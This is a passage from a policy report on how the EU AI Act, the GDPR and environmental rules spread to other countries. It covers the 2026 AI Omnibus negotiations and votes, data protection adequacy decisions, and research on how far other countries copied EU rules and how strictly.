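| Filter dangerous requests and answers | Yes, by switching the filter on according to the user's location |
| Mark AI-generated content | Mostly, though marked files will travel abroad |
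| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by maintaining a second version of the model |
| Test a model for dangerous abilities | Hardly, since the results hold for the same model everywhere |
| Protect the model's weights (the numbers it learnt in training) from theft | No, since a thief could use a stolen copy anywhere |

Iradukunda's argument is strongest for the last three duties and Christoph's for the first four. A user in Nairobi may therefore get a model that its developer tested under European rules, while Kenya's regulator has no right to see the results or to receive a report when something goes wrong. A national law would add most where developers can comply in one country without complying in others, and incident reporting is the clearest case.

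Countries outside the EU have been slow to copy the part of the AI Act that companies are most likely to apply worldwide, the duty on model developers to evaluate their models. None of the non-EU jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied imposes a binding duty of this kind.

### What companies have done so far

If companies were adopting the AI Act worldwide, early signs might appear in their public documents. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 AI providers in five countries. Only the French company Mistral explicitly mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document.

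The same documents use many terms from the GDPR. Five providers, including China's DeepSeek, name a "data controller", the GDPR's term for the organisation that decides how personal data is processed. Several companies changed "personal information" to "personal data", the GDPR's wording.

This collection of privacy policies is a limited measure of the Act's influence. It ends in August 2025, the month the duties on general-purpose models began and a year before the Commission could enforce them. Privacy policies are also a natural place to mention a data protection law, but not tests for dangerous abilities. Some companies have begun to replace the names of particular laws with phrases such as "applicable laws", so a search for the Act's name may miss some of its influence.

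The study is more useful as evidence of how companies respond to regulators. OpenAI expanded its privacy policy a month after Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, and xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after the Irish regulator went to court over X's use of personal data. Most regulatory actions in the study affected only the company involved. If the AI Act works the same way, its effects will appear after the first enforcement cases, and only at the companies involved.

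Tao and colleagues also found that companies divide their paperwork by region even under the GDPR. OpenAI has a separate European privacy policy, and xAI moved its European terms into an addendum in February 2025. This supports Christoph's view of documents, but Iradukunda's claim is about models, which this evidence doesn't cover.

### The AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed to amend the Act on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. The practical reasons it gave were that many governments had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules and that the standards companies needed were not ready. It also wanted to help European firms compete, a priority since Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness. Crum adds that the US government had been pushing back against EU digital rules. World Commerce Review points out that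 it is impossible to tell from public sources how much each reason counted.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. The Commission estimated that they could save up to €429.5 million a year, more than half of which would come from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand the AI they use.

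Industry groups mostly welcomed the proposal. In March 2026 several business organisations went further and asked for sectoral law to handle AI in products that already had their own safety rules. Consumer and civil society groups opposed both the delay and a plan to let companies stop registering systems they had judged not to be high-risk.

#### What the party groups wanted

The EPP Group wanted later dates and, as Axel Voss, one of its negotiators, put it in the group's *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI* (2026), "fewer overlapping rules and lower costs for companies". The group supported a ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people, but wanted to leave room for photo editing, medicine and fashion.

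The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), a group to the EPP's right, voted for the Parliament's position in committee but called it only a partial step. In *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*, the group also regretted the defeat of its amendment requiring the Commission to keep records of its exchanges with major AI providers. Michael McNamara of the liberal Renew Europe group, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, was glad that the compromise suited "at least the centrist parties".

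The plenary adopted the Parliament's position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The position replaced the Commission's flexible start dates, which depended on when standards were ready, with fixed ones. It added the ban on "nudifier" tools after a scandal in January over sexualised images made with Grok, the AI assistant of the social network X. It also called for lighter duties on products already covered by sectoral safety law, and this became the main point of conflict with the Council, which represents the member states.

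#### The talks that failed in April

Talks between negotiators from the Parliament and the Council on 28 April ended without a deal after 12 hours. The negotiators had already agreed on the new dates but disagreed about Annex I, the Act's list of product safety laws. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products under Section A, while products under Section B face AI requirements only through their own sector's legislation. The Parliament wanted to move laws from Section A to Section B, which would have taken products such as medical devices and toys out of the Act's direct reach.

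The participants gave conflicting accounts of who was to blame.

- The Council's Cypriot presidency told Reuters that reaching agreement with the Parliament had not been possible, as Foo (2026), in *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*, reported.
- Arba Kokalari, the EPP's lead negotiator, said the Council had to show that it was serious about cutting bureaucracy.
- Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens called it a "German EPP coup together with the far right". The Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* claims that the orders came from the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and that a Commission vice-president proposed the pause.
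- Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of Digital Europe, an industry association, said the delay showed that democracy was working.

The accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. Foo's sources said that some countries and some lawmakers insisted on the exemptions, so both institutions were divided. Bracy (2026), in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, reports that Merz had publicly backed easier rules for industrial AI, as the Greens suggested, but that doesn't show that anyone gave orders. Casovan (2026), in *AI Act Omnibus*, a commentary for privacy and AI governance professionals, reports that the Commission opposed the exemptions, but it could still have suggested a pause.

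Brando Benifei, one of the original Act's rapporteurs, warned that moving whole sectors into product regulations would replace one framework with "twelve separate compliance logics". The move would have been the most awkward change for a country that wants to copy the Act, because much of the law would then have sat in a dozen European regulations with no equivalent abroad.

#### The deal of 7 May

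The Parliament and the Council agreed on the amendment in the early hours of 7 May. According to Dell'Omodarme (2026), in *Parliament and the Council reach agreement on the amendment*, Kokalari said the Parliament had wanted to exempt twelve sectors but won an exemption only for machinery. The Commission can still add AI safety requirements for machinery through secondary legislation. In other sectors it can limit the Act's application where the sector's own law contains similar AI rules.

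The table compares the original Act, the Commission's proposal and the law that came out of the negotiations.

| Subject | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems with listed uses | From 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards or other tools are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after standards or other tools are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
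| Machine-readable marks, for systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | Six more months | From 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies ensure it | Governments and the Commission promote it | Companies take measures to support it |
| Systems the provider judges not high-risk | Provider registers them | No registration | Registration, with less information |
| Sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned, from 2 December 2026 |

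The law also narrows the meaning of "safety component". AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer triggers the high-risk duties, as long as its failure would not endanger health or safety.

The nudifier ban covers images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent, as well as any AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Providers break the ban if they sell a system designed to make such material, or one without adequate safeguards against making it. Deployers break it if they use a system to make such material. Negotiators listed the body parts that count as intimate in the law's preamble, which is not binding.

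#### The vote of 16 June

The Patriots for Europe, a nationalist group, first moved to reject the deal and lost by 468 votes to 135. The Parliament then approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* breaks the result down by group.

| Group | Leaning | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
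| European People's Party | Centre right | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | Centre left | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe | Liberal | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | Green and regionalist | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| Patriots for Europe | Nationalist right | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | Conservative right | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| The Left | Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | Far right | 0 | 0 | 22 |
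| Non-attached | Various | 9 | 14 | 5 |

Support had fallen by 146 votes since March, mostly on the right. The three groups to the right of the EPP supplied 135 of the 174 abstentions. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that all three thought the simplification did not go far enough. The Left and the Greens objected to reopening the Act at all, saying the EU had "yielded to blackmail", though both welcomed the nudifier ban. Most Greens then voted for the law, while most of The Left voted against it.

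The party groups split by nationality. Of the 73 French members who voted, 57 abstained. The 57 included most of the French liberals and Socialists, according to Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus*, although their groups as a whole were strongly in favour. A party group can move a text through the Parliament without the support of every national party in it, as one would expect from the manifesto studies.

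The Council adopted the law on 29 June. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The duties on general-purpose models remained, and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises those models, gained wider powers. Kokalari told the Parliament that it was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", though the pause applies to the high-risk rules, not the whole Act.

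### What the retreat means for countries copying the Act

A country that copied the 2024 text also copied its timetable and definitions, which do not change when the EU amends the Act. Brazil's Senate approved its EU-inspired bill nearly a year before the Commission proposed to amend the Act. A government that brings similar rules for high-risk AI into force within the next year will apply them before the EU does. Its regulator will have no European cases to learn from and perhaps no finished European standards to borrow, and companies will have to build their compliance systems for a smaller market first.

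The effect of the EU's postponement probably depends on why a government was copying the Act. A government that wanted to learn from European experience will have to wait until at least 2028 for evidence on whether the high-risk rules work, because the Omnibus postponed them before they had ever applied. The delay also shows that a regulator needs standards and designated authorities before the start date, which is a useful lesson for any country with fewer resources than the EU.

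Governments worried about investment will find the EU's retreat harder to ignore. Opponents of a strict national bill can now quote the Commission's own case for delay and its estimate of the savings. Exporters also have less reason to press for early national rules. For example, an African firm that supplies credit scores to a European bank, as in Okoro and Radeljić's scenario, now has until December 2027 to meet the EU's high-risk requirements.

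For candidates for EU membership, the amendments simply replace the original, so the weaker duties arrive along with the new ban.

Emulation may weaken most, because it depends on the Act's reputation. When the Council approved the Act in 2024, it said the law could set a global standard. Evidence of its global influence was already mixed before the Omnibus. Crum notes that the statement adopted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 shared many of the Act's concerns but did not name it as an inspiration, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the statement.

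Crum offers a less gloomy way to understand the revision. In "experimentalist governance", a theory developed by the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, governments facing an uncertain problem try different instruments, watch each other's results and copy selectively, without a central authority setting the rules. On this view, a country could keep the Act's risk categories, reject its timetable and adopt the nudifier ban, and the EU could in turn borrow from that country. The theory describes the spread of AI rules since 2024 fairly well. It is less reassuring about safety, because governments can learn from results only if somebody applies the rules long enough to produce them.

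Other countries may copy the nudifier ban more readily than the rules the EU postponed, because the ban specifies the prohibited conduct, who is responsible and the date it applies. But as with the deepfake laws on the IPU's list, a similar ban elsewhere would be poor evidence of outside influence unless it repeated a detail of the EU's version, such as liability for selling a system without adequate safeguards.

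Evidence that the EU's retreat influenced other countries could include a minister or a bill's sponsor citing the Omnibus when postponing a deadline, or a pending bill dropping machinery from its high-risk list soon after the EU did. A later start date alone would be weak evidence, because governments often postpone difficult laws for reasons unrelated to the EU.

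## What spread and what was lost in data protection law

Data protection laws have been spreading for half a century, while the AI Act is too recent to show how its provisions fare abroad. Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973, and 172 countries had one by March 2025, according to *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf, 2025). An average of 3.3 countries a year joined them over the whole period, and 5.4 a year since 2020. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, has surveyed these laws regularly since 2011.

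The number of countries with data protection laws depends on who counts them. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 144 as of late 2024 in Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*. *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*, a later update by Simpson, puts the number at 179 of 240 jurisdictions. Most of the increase must come from a change of method, since Greenleaf finds only about five new laws a year. Greenleaf's work is more useful than a simple total because he also records which provisions the laws contain.

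### From the OECD guidelines to the GDPR

Two international bodies wrote rules for personal data around 1980. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, issued non-binding guidelines. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty, Convention 108, for signature in 1981. Greenleaf (2018), in *Convention 108 and Convention 108+*, finds nine elements common to both texts and treats them as the definition of a data privacy law. One is a person's right to see and correct the data others hold about them.

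The EU's 1995 directive contained ten further elements, including an independent regulator and limits on sending data abroad. Its successor, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018.

The Council of Europe then borrowed from the EU. In 2001 it added requirements for a regulator and limits on data exports to Convention 108, and in 2018 it opened for signature an updated version, Convention 108+, with many of the GDPR's new rules. Greenleaf (2016), in *Renewing data protection Convention 108*, calls the update "GDPR Lite". Convention 108+ has no explicit right to erasure, no duty to tell individuals about a serious data breach and no fines based on a company's worldwide turnover.

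### Regulators who could stop the data

The European Commission presented the 1995 directive as a single-market measure. It argued that seven member states had data protection laws and that differences between those laws might impede the flow of data across borders, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Perspectives on the General Data Protection Regulation Of the European Union*.

In a 2008 article, Abraham Newman, an American political scientist, gave more credit to the national regulators, arguing that they pushed for the directive while the Commission hesitated and much of industry opposed it. Their strongest argument was that they could already block data transfers to other countries. In 1989 the French regulator, the CNIL, refused to let Fiat send staff records from France to Italy, which had no data protection law, until the company promised by contract to protect the records.

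The two accounts are compatible, because data faced obstacles at borders only where a regulator could create them. But Newman's account explains more of the result. The directive required an independent regulator in every member state, and firms that wanted data to move freely had no obvious reason to ask for one.

### How an adequacy decision works

The directive applied the French regulator's method to the rest of the world. Companies could send personal data outside Europe only under certain conditions. The simplest was for the Commission to formally find that the destination protected data well enough. The GDPR kept this procedure.

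*Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) describes an adequacy decision as a finding that a country, territory, sector or international organisation protects data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to EU law. The decision takes four steps.

1. The Commission examines the country's law and practice. It looks for rights that people can enforce, an independent regulator, and safeguards on public authorities' access to data.
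2. The Commission drafts a decision, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives an opinion on it.
3. Representatives of the member states vote, and the Commission adopts the decision.
4. The Commission reviews the decision at least every four years. It can suspend or withdraw it, and the EU's Court of Justice can annul it.

The test on government access to data has become much harder to pass. Early decisions were brief and dealt mainly with commercial privacy, according to *GDPR and international trade*, a study by Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium. After Edward Snowden disclosed American surveillance programmes in 2013, the court twice annulled the arrangements for sending data to the United States, and the Commission now has to study foreign surveillance law as well.

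A company in an EU country can send staff or customer records to an "adequate" country without further safeguards. For transfers to other countries, it usually relies on standard contractual clauses, ready-made terms in which the recipient promises to protect the data. ITIF's *The Role and Value of Standard Contractual Clauses in EU-U.S. Digital Trade* (2020) cites an industry survey of nearly 300 mostly European firms, of which about 85 percent used these clauses. Adequacy therefore reduces paperwork and legal risk, but data transfers continue without it.

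Governments seeking an EU adequacy decision have a reason to copy EU law, because they have less to explain to the Commission if they use the EU's own concepts. Joining Convention 108 also helps, since the GDPR's preamble states that the Commission should take it into account.

### Brazil's path to adequacy

Brazil's General Data Protection Law, passed in 2018, closely follows the GDPR, but at first Brazil had no regulator to enforce it. Greenleaf's 2018 survey lists Brazil among nine countries that had created an authority in law but not yet appointed one. The regulator began work inside the president's office and became an autonomous agency only in 2022.

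Brazilian courts and legislators strengthened the law in other ways. An emergency measure of April 2020 made telecoms companies share customers' data with the state statistics agency. The national bar association and several political parties challenged it, and in its ruling the Supreme Court recognised data protection as a fundamental right separate from privacy. Congress added the right to the constitution in February 2022.

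The adequacy procedure itself was quick. The Commission opened it on 5 September 2025, the European Data Protection Board gave its opinion on 4 November, and the Commission adopted the decision on 26 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commission implementing decision on the adequate level of protection of personal data*, 2026). Brazil recognised the EU's rules in return a day later. Data can now move both ways for business, administration and research without extra safeguards (Kanstinger, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*, 2026). The decision was also part of a wider trade partnership (Duball, *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*).

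The Commission approved the features that Brazil had added since 2018. LexisNexis' *Commission adopts adequacy decision on Brazil's data protection regime* lists them as enforceable rights, an independent authority and safeguards on access by the state. This is consistent with Brazil changing its law to win adequacy, but the constitutional right came from a domestic lawsuit, and Brazil might have wanted an autonomous regulator anyway.

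Japan is a clearer but less encouraging case of a change made for the EU's sake. According to Greenleaf's 2018 slides, the draft adequacy decision on Japan relied on provisions that applied only to personal data from the EU. A European customer of a Japanese firm could thus have protections that a Japanese customer of the same firm lacked. *Global Data Privacy* (Schwartz 2019) compares Japan with the United States and finds that the EU negotiates adequacy country by country and applies the standard flexibly. The American adequacy decision covers only companies that sign up to a special framework, so the United States obtained it without passing a general privacy law.

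### How much did the reward matter?

Early observers thought adequacy mattered a great deal. Waters (2003), in *The European influence on privacy law and practice*, attributed the EU's influence mainly to the directive's rules on transfers. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *International privacy protection* argued that Australia had to meet international expectations so that its organisations would not lose out in foreign markets.

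Few countries have obtained adequacy, however. Conesa Legal, a law firm, lists 16 adequate countries and territories, including Guernsey, Jersey, the Isle of Man and the Faroe Islands. About 140 countries and territories outside the European Economic Area have a data privacy law, so around nine in ten of them have a law but not adequacy. None of the 16 is African, but on 16 November 2026 *Joint press statement* (McGrath and Kassait, 2026) announced progress towards mutual adequacy between the EU and Kenya, seven years after Kenya passed its law.

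The hope of an EU adequacy decision may still have persuaded governments that never got one. Boshe and Goberna Caride, in *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order in Africa*, favor the view that African legislators were protecting their economies from the threat of the EU's data transfer rules. But Mauritius's data protection office gave a reason closer to emulation in 2018, when it wrote that respecting the GDPR guarded the country's reputation as safe and democratic.

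ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism", driven by economic pressure with little regard for local priorities. The EU did set a condition, but the threat is weaker than the phrase suggests because standard contracts are widely used.

Adequacy status also becomes a weaker incentive once a country has it. The EU has recognised Argentina's data protection as adequate since 2003, but CEPA, a Washington think tank, judges that the country's law needs modernising. Reviews do keep some attention on partner countries. In November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a statement on the first review of South Korea's adequacy decision. CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD* reports that the statement deals mainly with changes to Korean law.

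Other governments have copied the adequacy mechanism. Nigeria's implementing rules treat all countries of the European Economic Area as adequate, and China has adopted a similar clause, according to CNIL's *The European model*. Monaco lists the countries it considers adequate in a ministerial order, the Journal de Monaco's *Arrêté Ministériel n° 2026-548 du 30 septembre 2026*. Several governments may therefore restrict data transfers to a country with a weak law.

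### Greenleaf's comparison, element by element

Greenleaf first compared data protection laws outside Europe with European standards in a 2012 article, which the blog barnoldlaw (2012) excerpts. For 33 of the 39 such laws then in force, he counted how many of the directive's additional elements each contained. The average was about seven out of ten, a resemblance he described as one "on paper". By November 2018, there were 75 laws outside Europe, and the average was still at least seven. The 20 largest economies outside Europe with a law scored slightly lower, at six.

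For the 2018 slides, he also checked the laws of more than 30 countries outside Europe for newer elements taken from the GDPR and Convention 108+. The table gives his totals and sorts the countries he names by region.

| Element | Greenleaf's total | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator can issue binding decisions and fines | 20 | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| Right to object to processing | 17 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
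| Companies report serious data breaches to the regulator | 15 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Stricter rules on consent | 11 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Extra protection for biometric or genetic data | 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Compulsory data protection officers | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Direct liability for firms that process data for others | 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Impact assessments for high-risk processing | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Regulators must cooperate on international complaints | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
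| Companies must be able to demonstrate compliance | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The regional columns for fines and the right to object add up to less than the totals because Greenleaf names only 18 and 16 different countries, respectively. All the figures are minimums because he had checked fewer than half the laws outside Europe.

Legislators copied powers and rights far more often than duties to prepare in advance. An impact assessment requires a company to study the risks before it starts processing data, and a duty to demonstrate compliance requires it to keep the evidence. Both need staff, records and a regulator able to understand those records. The survey dates from the GDPR's first year, so legislators had had little time to copy its newest duties. Some of the more common elements are also older, such as the right to object, which was already in the 1995 directive.

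The regions also borrowed different provisions. African countries account for nearly all the laws with a right to object, while breach reporting is spread evenly across the world. California required companies to notify people of breaches from 2003, long before the GDPR, so a country that adopted this duty may have taken it from American or European law.

The GDPR's influence has since grown. Greenleaf (2022) reports in *Now 157 Countries* that twelve countries passed their first data privacy laws in the year to March 2022, and that the GDPR substantially shaped most of them. Greenleaf (2025) judges for the first time, in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, that revisions of existing laws matter more than new ones. Chile, for example, revised its law in late 2024 after working since 2017 on a draft very similar to the GDPR.

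### What importers left out or changed

No major country has copied the GDPR whole. Freshfields' *Global trends in privacy laws* compares it to a menu from which legislators choose. Boshe and Goberna Caride identify principles that African legislators left out. Algeria, Egypt and Mauritania left transparency off their lists of basic principles, although telling people how an organisation uses their data is a core European idea. Ghana left out integrity and confidentiality. Nigeria omitted the principles that organisations should collect no more data than they need and use it only for a stated purpose.

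It is hard to know whether the omissions were deliberate. Nigeria's regulator made the GDPR, and European courts' interpretation of it, persuasive authority wherever the Nigerian rules lack a principle. Comparing only the two lists of principles would therefore overstate the loss.

Some countries added rules. Eswatini's 2022 law requires its regulator to create a system for class actions, in which many people bring one claim together. The idea comes from the Southern African Development Community's non-binding model law. Rwanda, South Africa and Nigeria require companies to keep some data inside the country, which conflicts with the GDPR's aim of letting data move.

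In Latin America, the European model replaced a home-grown one that was stronger in at least one respect. Several countries had a constitutional remedy called habeas data, which lets people demand the records that others hold about them. It grew out of military rule, when families searched for relatives who had disappeared. It covers police and intelligence agencies, whereas the GDPR allows governments to restrict people's rights for national security. The Dominican Republic's constitutional court struck down a law resembling the GDPR because it restricted people's rights over the intelligence services' databases. Boshe and Goberna Caride therefore reject the view that data protection in the region is simply a product of the Brussels effect.

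### Regulators and the state, on paper and in practice

Many countries wrote an independent regulator into law, but some were slow to set one up. In Greenleaf's 2018 survey, 90 percent of the 128 countries with a data protection law had provided for a separate authority. Eight laws created none, and nine more countries had not yet appointed the authority their law provided for. Ecuador passed its law in 2021 and set up its agency years later, according to Simpson's directory.

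Estimates of how many countries with a privacy law have a regulator to enforce it vary widely. *GDPR at Three* (2021), a summary of the regulation's first three years, counts 144 countries with a national privacy law in May 2021 and only 60 with a privacy enforcement authority. That is about 42 percent, far below Greenleaf's 90 percent, so the two must define an authority differently. If the lower figure is the better guide, more than half the countries with a law had no one to enforce it. Neither figure measures whether regulators have the budget or staff to do their work.

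A government can also abolish an independent regulator. Mexico joined Convention 108 in 2018, but in 2025 it closed its autonomous data protection agency and gave the agency's duties to a ministry.

Fines are the most visible difference between Europe and the countries that copied its law. Mayer Brown's *Global Privacy Watchlist* (2026) puts total GDPR fines at more than €5.88 billion. The 20 laws in Greenleaf's table gave their regulators the power to fine, but there is no comparable worldwide total to show how often they have used it. Convention 108+, the version of the standard aimed at the rest of the world, does not require fines to depend on turnover. A fixed maximum large enough to deter a local clinic may be too small to deter a global platform.

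As data protection law spread, limits on governments were weakened in some cases but not others. Nine in ten laws in the 2018 survey covered both public bodies and companies. According to Greenleaf's 2012 article, the laws in Vietnam, Malaysia and India left out the public sector. The African Union's Malabo Convention of 2014, a treaty on cyber security and personal data, weakened the standard by requiring states to recognise "the prerogative of the State" alongside individual rights, but Boshe and Goberna Caride found no trace of that clause in African national laws.

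The Council of Europe has moved the other way. When governments finished the text of Convention 108+ in 2016, Russia tried repeatedly to exclude "State secrets". The other parties refused and allowed exceptions in national law only if they respected the essence of people's rights. In 2024, after Russia's expulsion, the Council's AI convention exempted national security, so the exemption must have had other supporters.

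### The regulators' networks

Data protection officials meet through several international bodies. The largest, the Global Privacy Assembly, began in 1979 as an annual conference of privacy commissioners. *Global Data Privacy 2021* (Greenleaf, 2021) reports that membership of such bodies has become "the rule" for data protection authorities.

In 2020 a Global Privacy Assembly working group compared the principles, individual rights and transfer rules in the world's main privacy frameworks. The British regulator chaired the group, and its members came from countries as different as Gabon, the Philippines, Uruguay and the United States, according to the assembly's *Policy Strategy Working Group* (2020). The European Commission, which decides on adequacy, attended as an observer alongside officials from countries that might want an adequacy decision.

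The Ibero-American Data Protection Network, which connects authorities in Latin America with those of Spain and Portugal, went further and adopted standards in 2017 to harmonise legislation across the region. Their preamble names the GDPR as a benchmark. Latin American legislators could therefore take European rules from a Spanish-language text that their own regulators had approved. This makes the network's influence hard to isolate, since a clause on impact assessments in a Latin American law might come from the network's standards or directly from the GDPR.

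Regulators also help each other in practical ways. Morocco and Tunisia signed cooperation agreements with Belgium on data transfers, and European authorities have promised to assist newer authorities. Regulators who return from meetings with their foreign counterparts can issue guidance or open investigations without waiting for a bill, whereas the parliamentarians who met in Kuala Lumpur to discuss AI had no such powers.

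### Why AI law has no adequacy decision

Governments that copy the AI Act get nothing like adequacy in return, because the Act regulates products that arrive in Europe, where the authorities can inspect them. The GDPR restricts data that leaves Europe for places where European regulators have little reach, so the destination country's law matters. A Brazilian company that sells hiring software in Germany will have to meet the AI Act's requirements whether or not Brazil passes its own AI bill.

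The Act's closest thing to a reward for countries that copy it is a narrow clause on testing. It lets the EU authorise bodies in a foreign country to certify high-risk systems if that country has an agreement with the EU. This would save exporters some cost and delay, but it depends on competent laboratories and a trade agreement, so a country can't qualify just by copying the Act.

An international scheme can struggle without such an incentive. APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, runs a voluntary system that certifies companies' handling of data across borders. *Global Data Privacy Laws 2019* (Greenleaf, 2019) judged the system to be of negligible practical significance, with 27 certified companies. Voluntary AI guidance such as ASEAN's offers companies even less, because it comes with no certificate.

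Privacy rules also had older law to build on. Crum notes that concerns such as privacy and defamation had clear precedents before the internet, while AI brings uncertainties that regulators are still trying to define. Legislators in 1995 could draw on 15 years of experience with the OECD guidelines and Convention 108, but nobody has yet applied the AI Act's main high-risk rules.

The EU offered adequacy throughout the period Greenleaf studied, yet impact assessments appeared in only four of the laws he checked. The AI Act's duties to test systems and manage their risks demand similar work from companies and similar skill from regulators, but the EU offers no reward to governments that copy them.

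## What spread and what was lost in environmental law

Environmental rules have spread since about 1970 without any general reward like an adequacy decision. They are easier to compare than privacy laws because many contain a number, such as the grams of carbon monoxide a car may emit per kilometre, so researchers can check whether a country that copied a rule made it as strict as the original.

### Why energy taxes spread slowly

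*The Diffusion of New Environmental Policy Instruments* (Tews, Busch and Jörgens, 2002) compares four instruments in the OECD countries and in Central and Eastern Europe. Environmental plans set a government's long-term goals. Eco-labels are voluntary marks for products that an independent body has checked. Access-to-information laws let citizens request information that public authorities hold, including environmental data. Energy and carbon taxes raise the price of fuel to cut emissions.

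| Instrument | Early adopters | Spread by about 2000 | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental plans | Denmark 1988, Netherlands 1989 | Almost two-thirds of OECD countries and about 80 percent of the more developed Eastern ones, within a decade | The officials who write them |
| Eco-labels | West Germany 1978, Canada 1988 | 23 OECD countries and 6 in Eastern Europe | Firms that choose to apply |
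| Access to information | Sweden 1949, Finland 1951, United States 1966 | About 80 percent of all the countries | Public authorities |
| Energy or carbon taxes | Finland 1990, Norway and Sweden 1991 | At least nine European countries by 2001 | Energy users, above all heavy industry |

Tews and colleagues argue that policies which shift costs onto powerful groups spread slowly, especially if those groups can move abroad. A steel company knows what an energy tax will cost it, belongs to an association that can lobby, and can point to foreign rivals that don't pay. The benefit, a slightly cooler climate, is shared by everyone, so few people will campaign for the tax as hard as the company campaigns against it. The Clinton administration's energy tax failed in 1993 and an Australian greenhouse levy failed in 1994, both after energy-intensive industries complained about foreign competition. The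 OECD, the UN and the EU had all promoted such taxes, which suggests that international encouragement can't overcome strong domestic opposition.

The comparison between plans and taxes is the most convincing, because both became international issues in the late 1980s. Whether eco-labels spread faster than taxes depends on when one starts counting. Eight countries had an eco-label eleven years after West Germany introduced its label, while at least nine had an energy or carbon tax eleven years after Finland introduced its carbon tax. Eco-labels began to spread quickly in 1989, when four Nordic countries introduced a joint label and Japan and the United States launched their own, and the pace rose again when the EU adopted one in 1992. The European Commission proposed a common energy tax that year, but member states did not agree to it.

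Every government that adopted the taxes weakened them by giving exemptions or rebates to energy-intensive industry. Finland held out the longest, but it lowered some industrial rates in its 1996 reform, after it had joined the EU and its power companies had begun to compete with foreign ones. In Germany, the extra burden on most companies was less than 1 percent of turnover, and in most industrial sectors the accompanying cut in pension contributions was worth more than the tax. This is dilution by narrower scope, since the companies with the most emissions to cut had the weakest incentive to do so.

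The instruments that spread easily tended to change little. Most countries' environmental plans did not drastically change their existing policies. Albania and Macedonia passed access-to-information laws although their authorities had little capacity to gather the information. Tews and colleagues suspect that governments adopt such measures partly to look like responsible members of the international community, an example of emulation. The same reasoning would explain why national AI strategies outnumber binding AI laws by more than three to one.

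The study interprets a plot of adoption dates without a statistical test, and its conclusions are explicitly preliminary. It covers only four instruments, so it can't separate the effect of cost from the other differences between a tax and a label. Evidence from a larger set of policies also complicates the argument. By 1990, 46 percent of the countries studied had a levy on industry's heavy fuel oil, although no international rule required one, while 8 percent taxed households' electricity, so voters may be as hard to tax as steel companies.

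### Meetings spread rules, but not their strictness

That larger set comes from *Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008), which covers 40 environmental policies in 24 countries in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. Twenty-one of the countries were European, and the others were the United States, Japan and Mexico. The average policy existed in 11 percent of the 24 countries in 1970 and in 78 percent by 2000.

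Holzinger and colleagues then compared every possible pair of countries, 276 in all. For each policy, they asked up to three questions.

- Do both countries have the policy, for example a limit on lead in petrol? (40 policies)
- Do they use the same instrument, such as a limit or a tax? (28 policies)
- How close are the settings, meaning the exact limit or tax rate? (21 policies)

The answers add up to a similarity score out of 89, which is converted to a percentage. The average pair of countries scored 4 percent in 1970 and 56 percent in 2000. But the 2000 score was 65 percent for having the same policies and only 33 percent for their settings. Much of the strictness was evidently lost as the policies spread, although some countries chose stricter limits than the rest.

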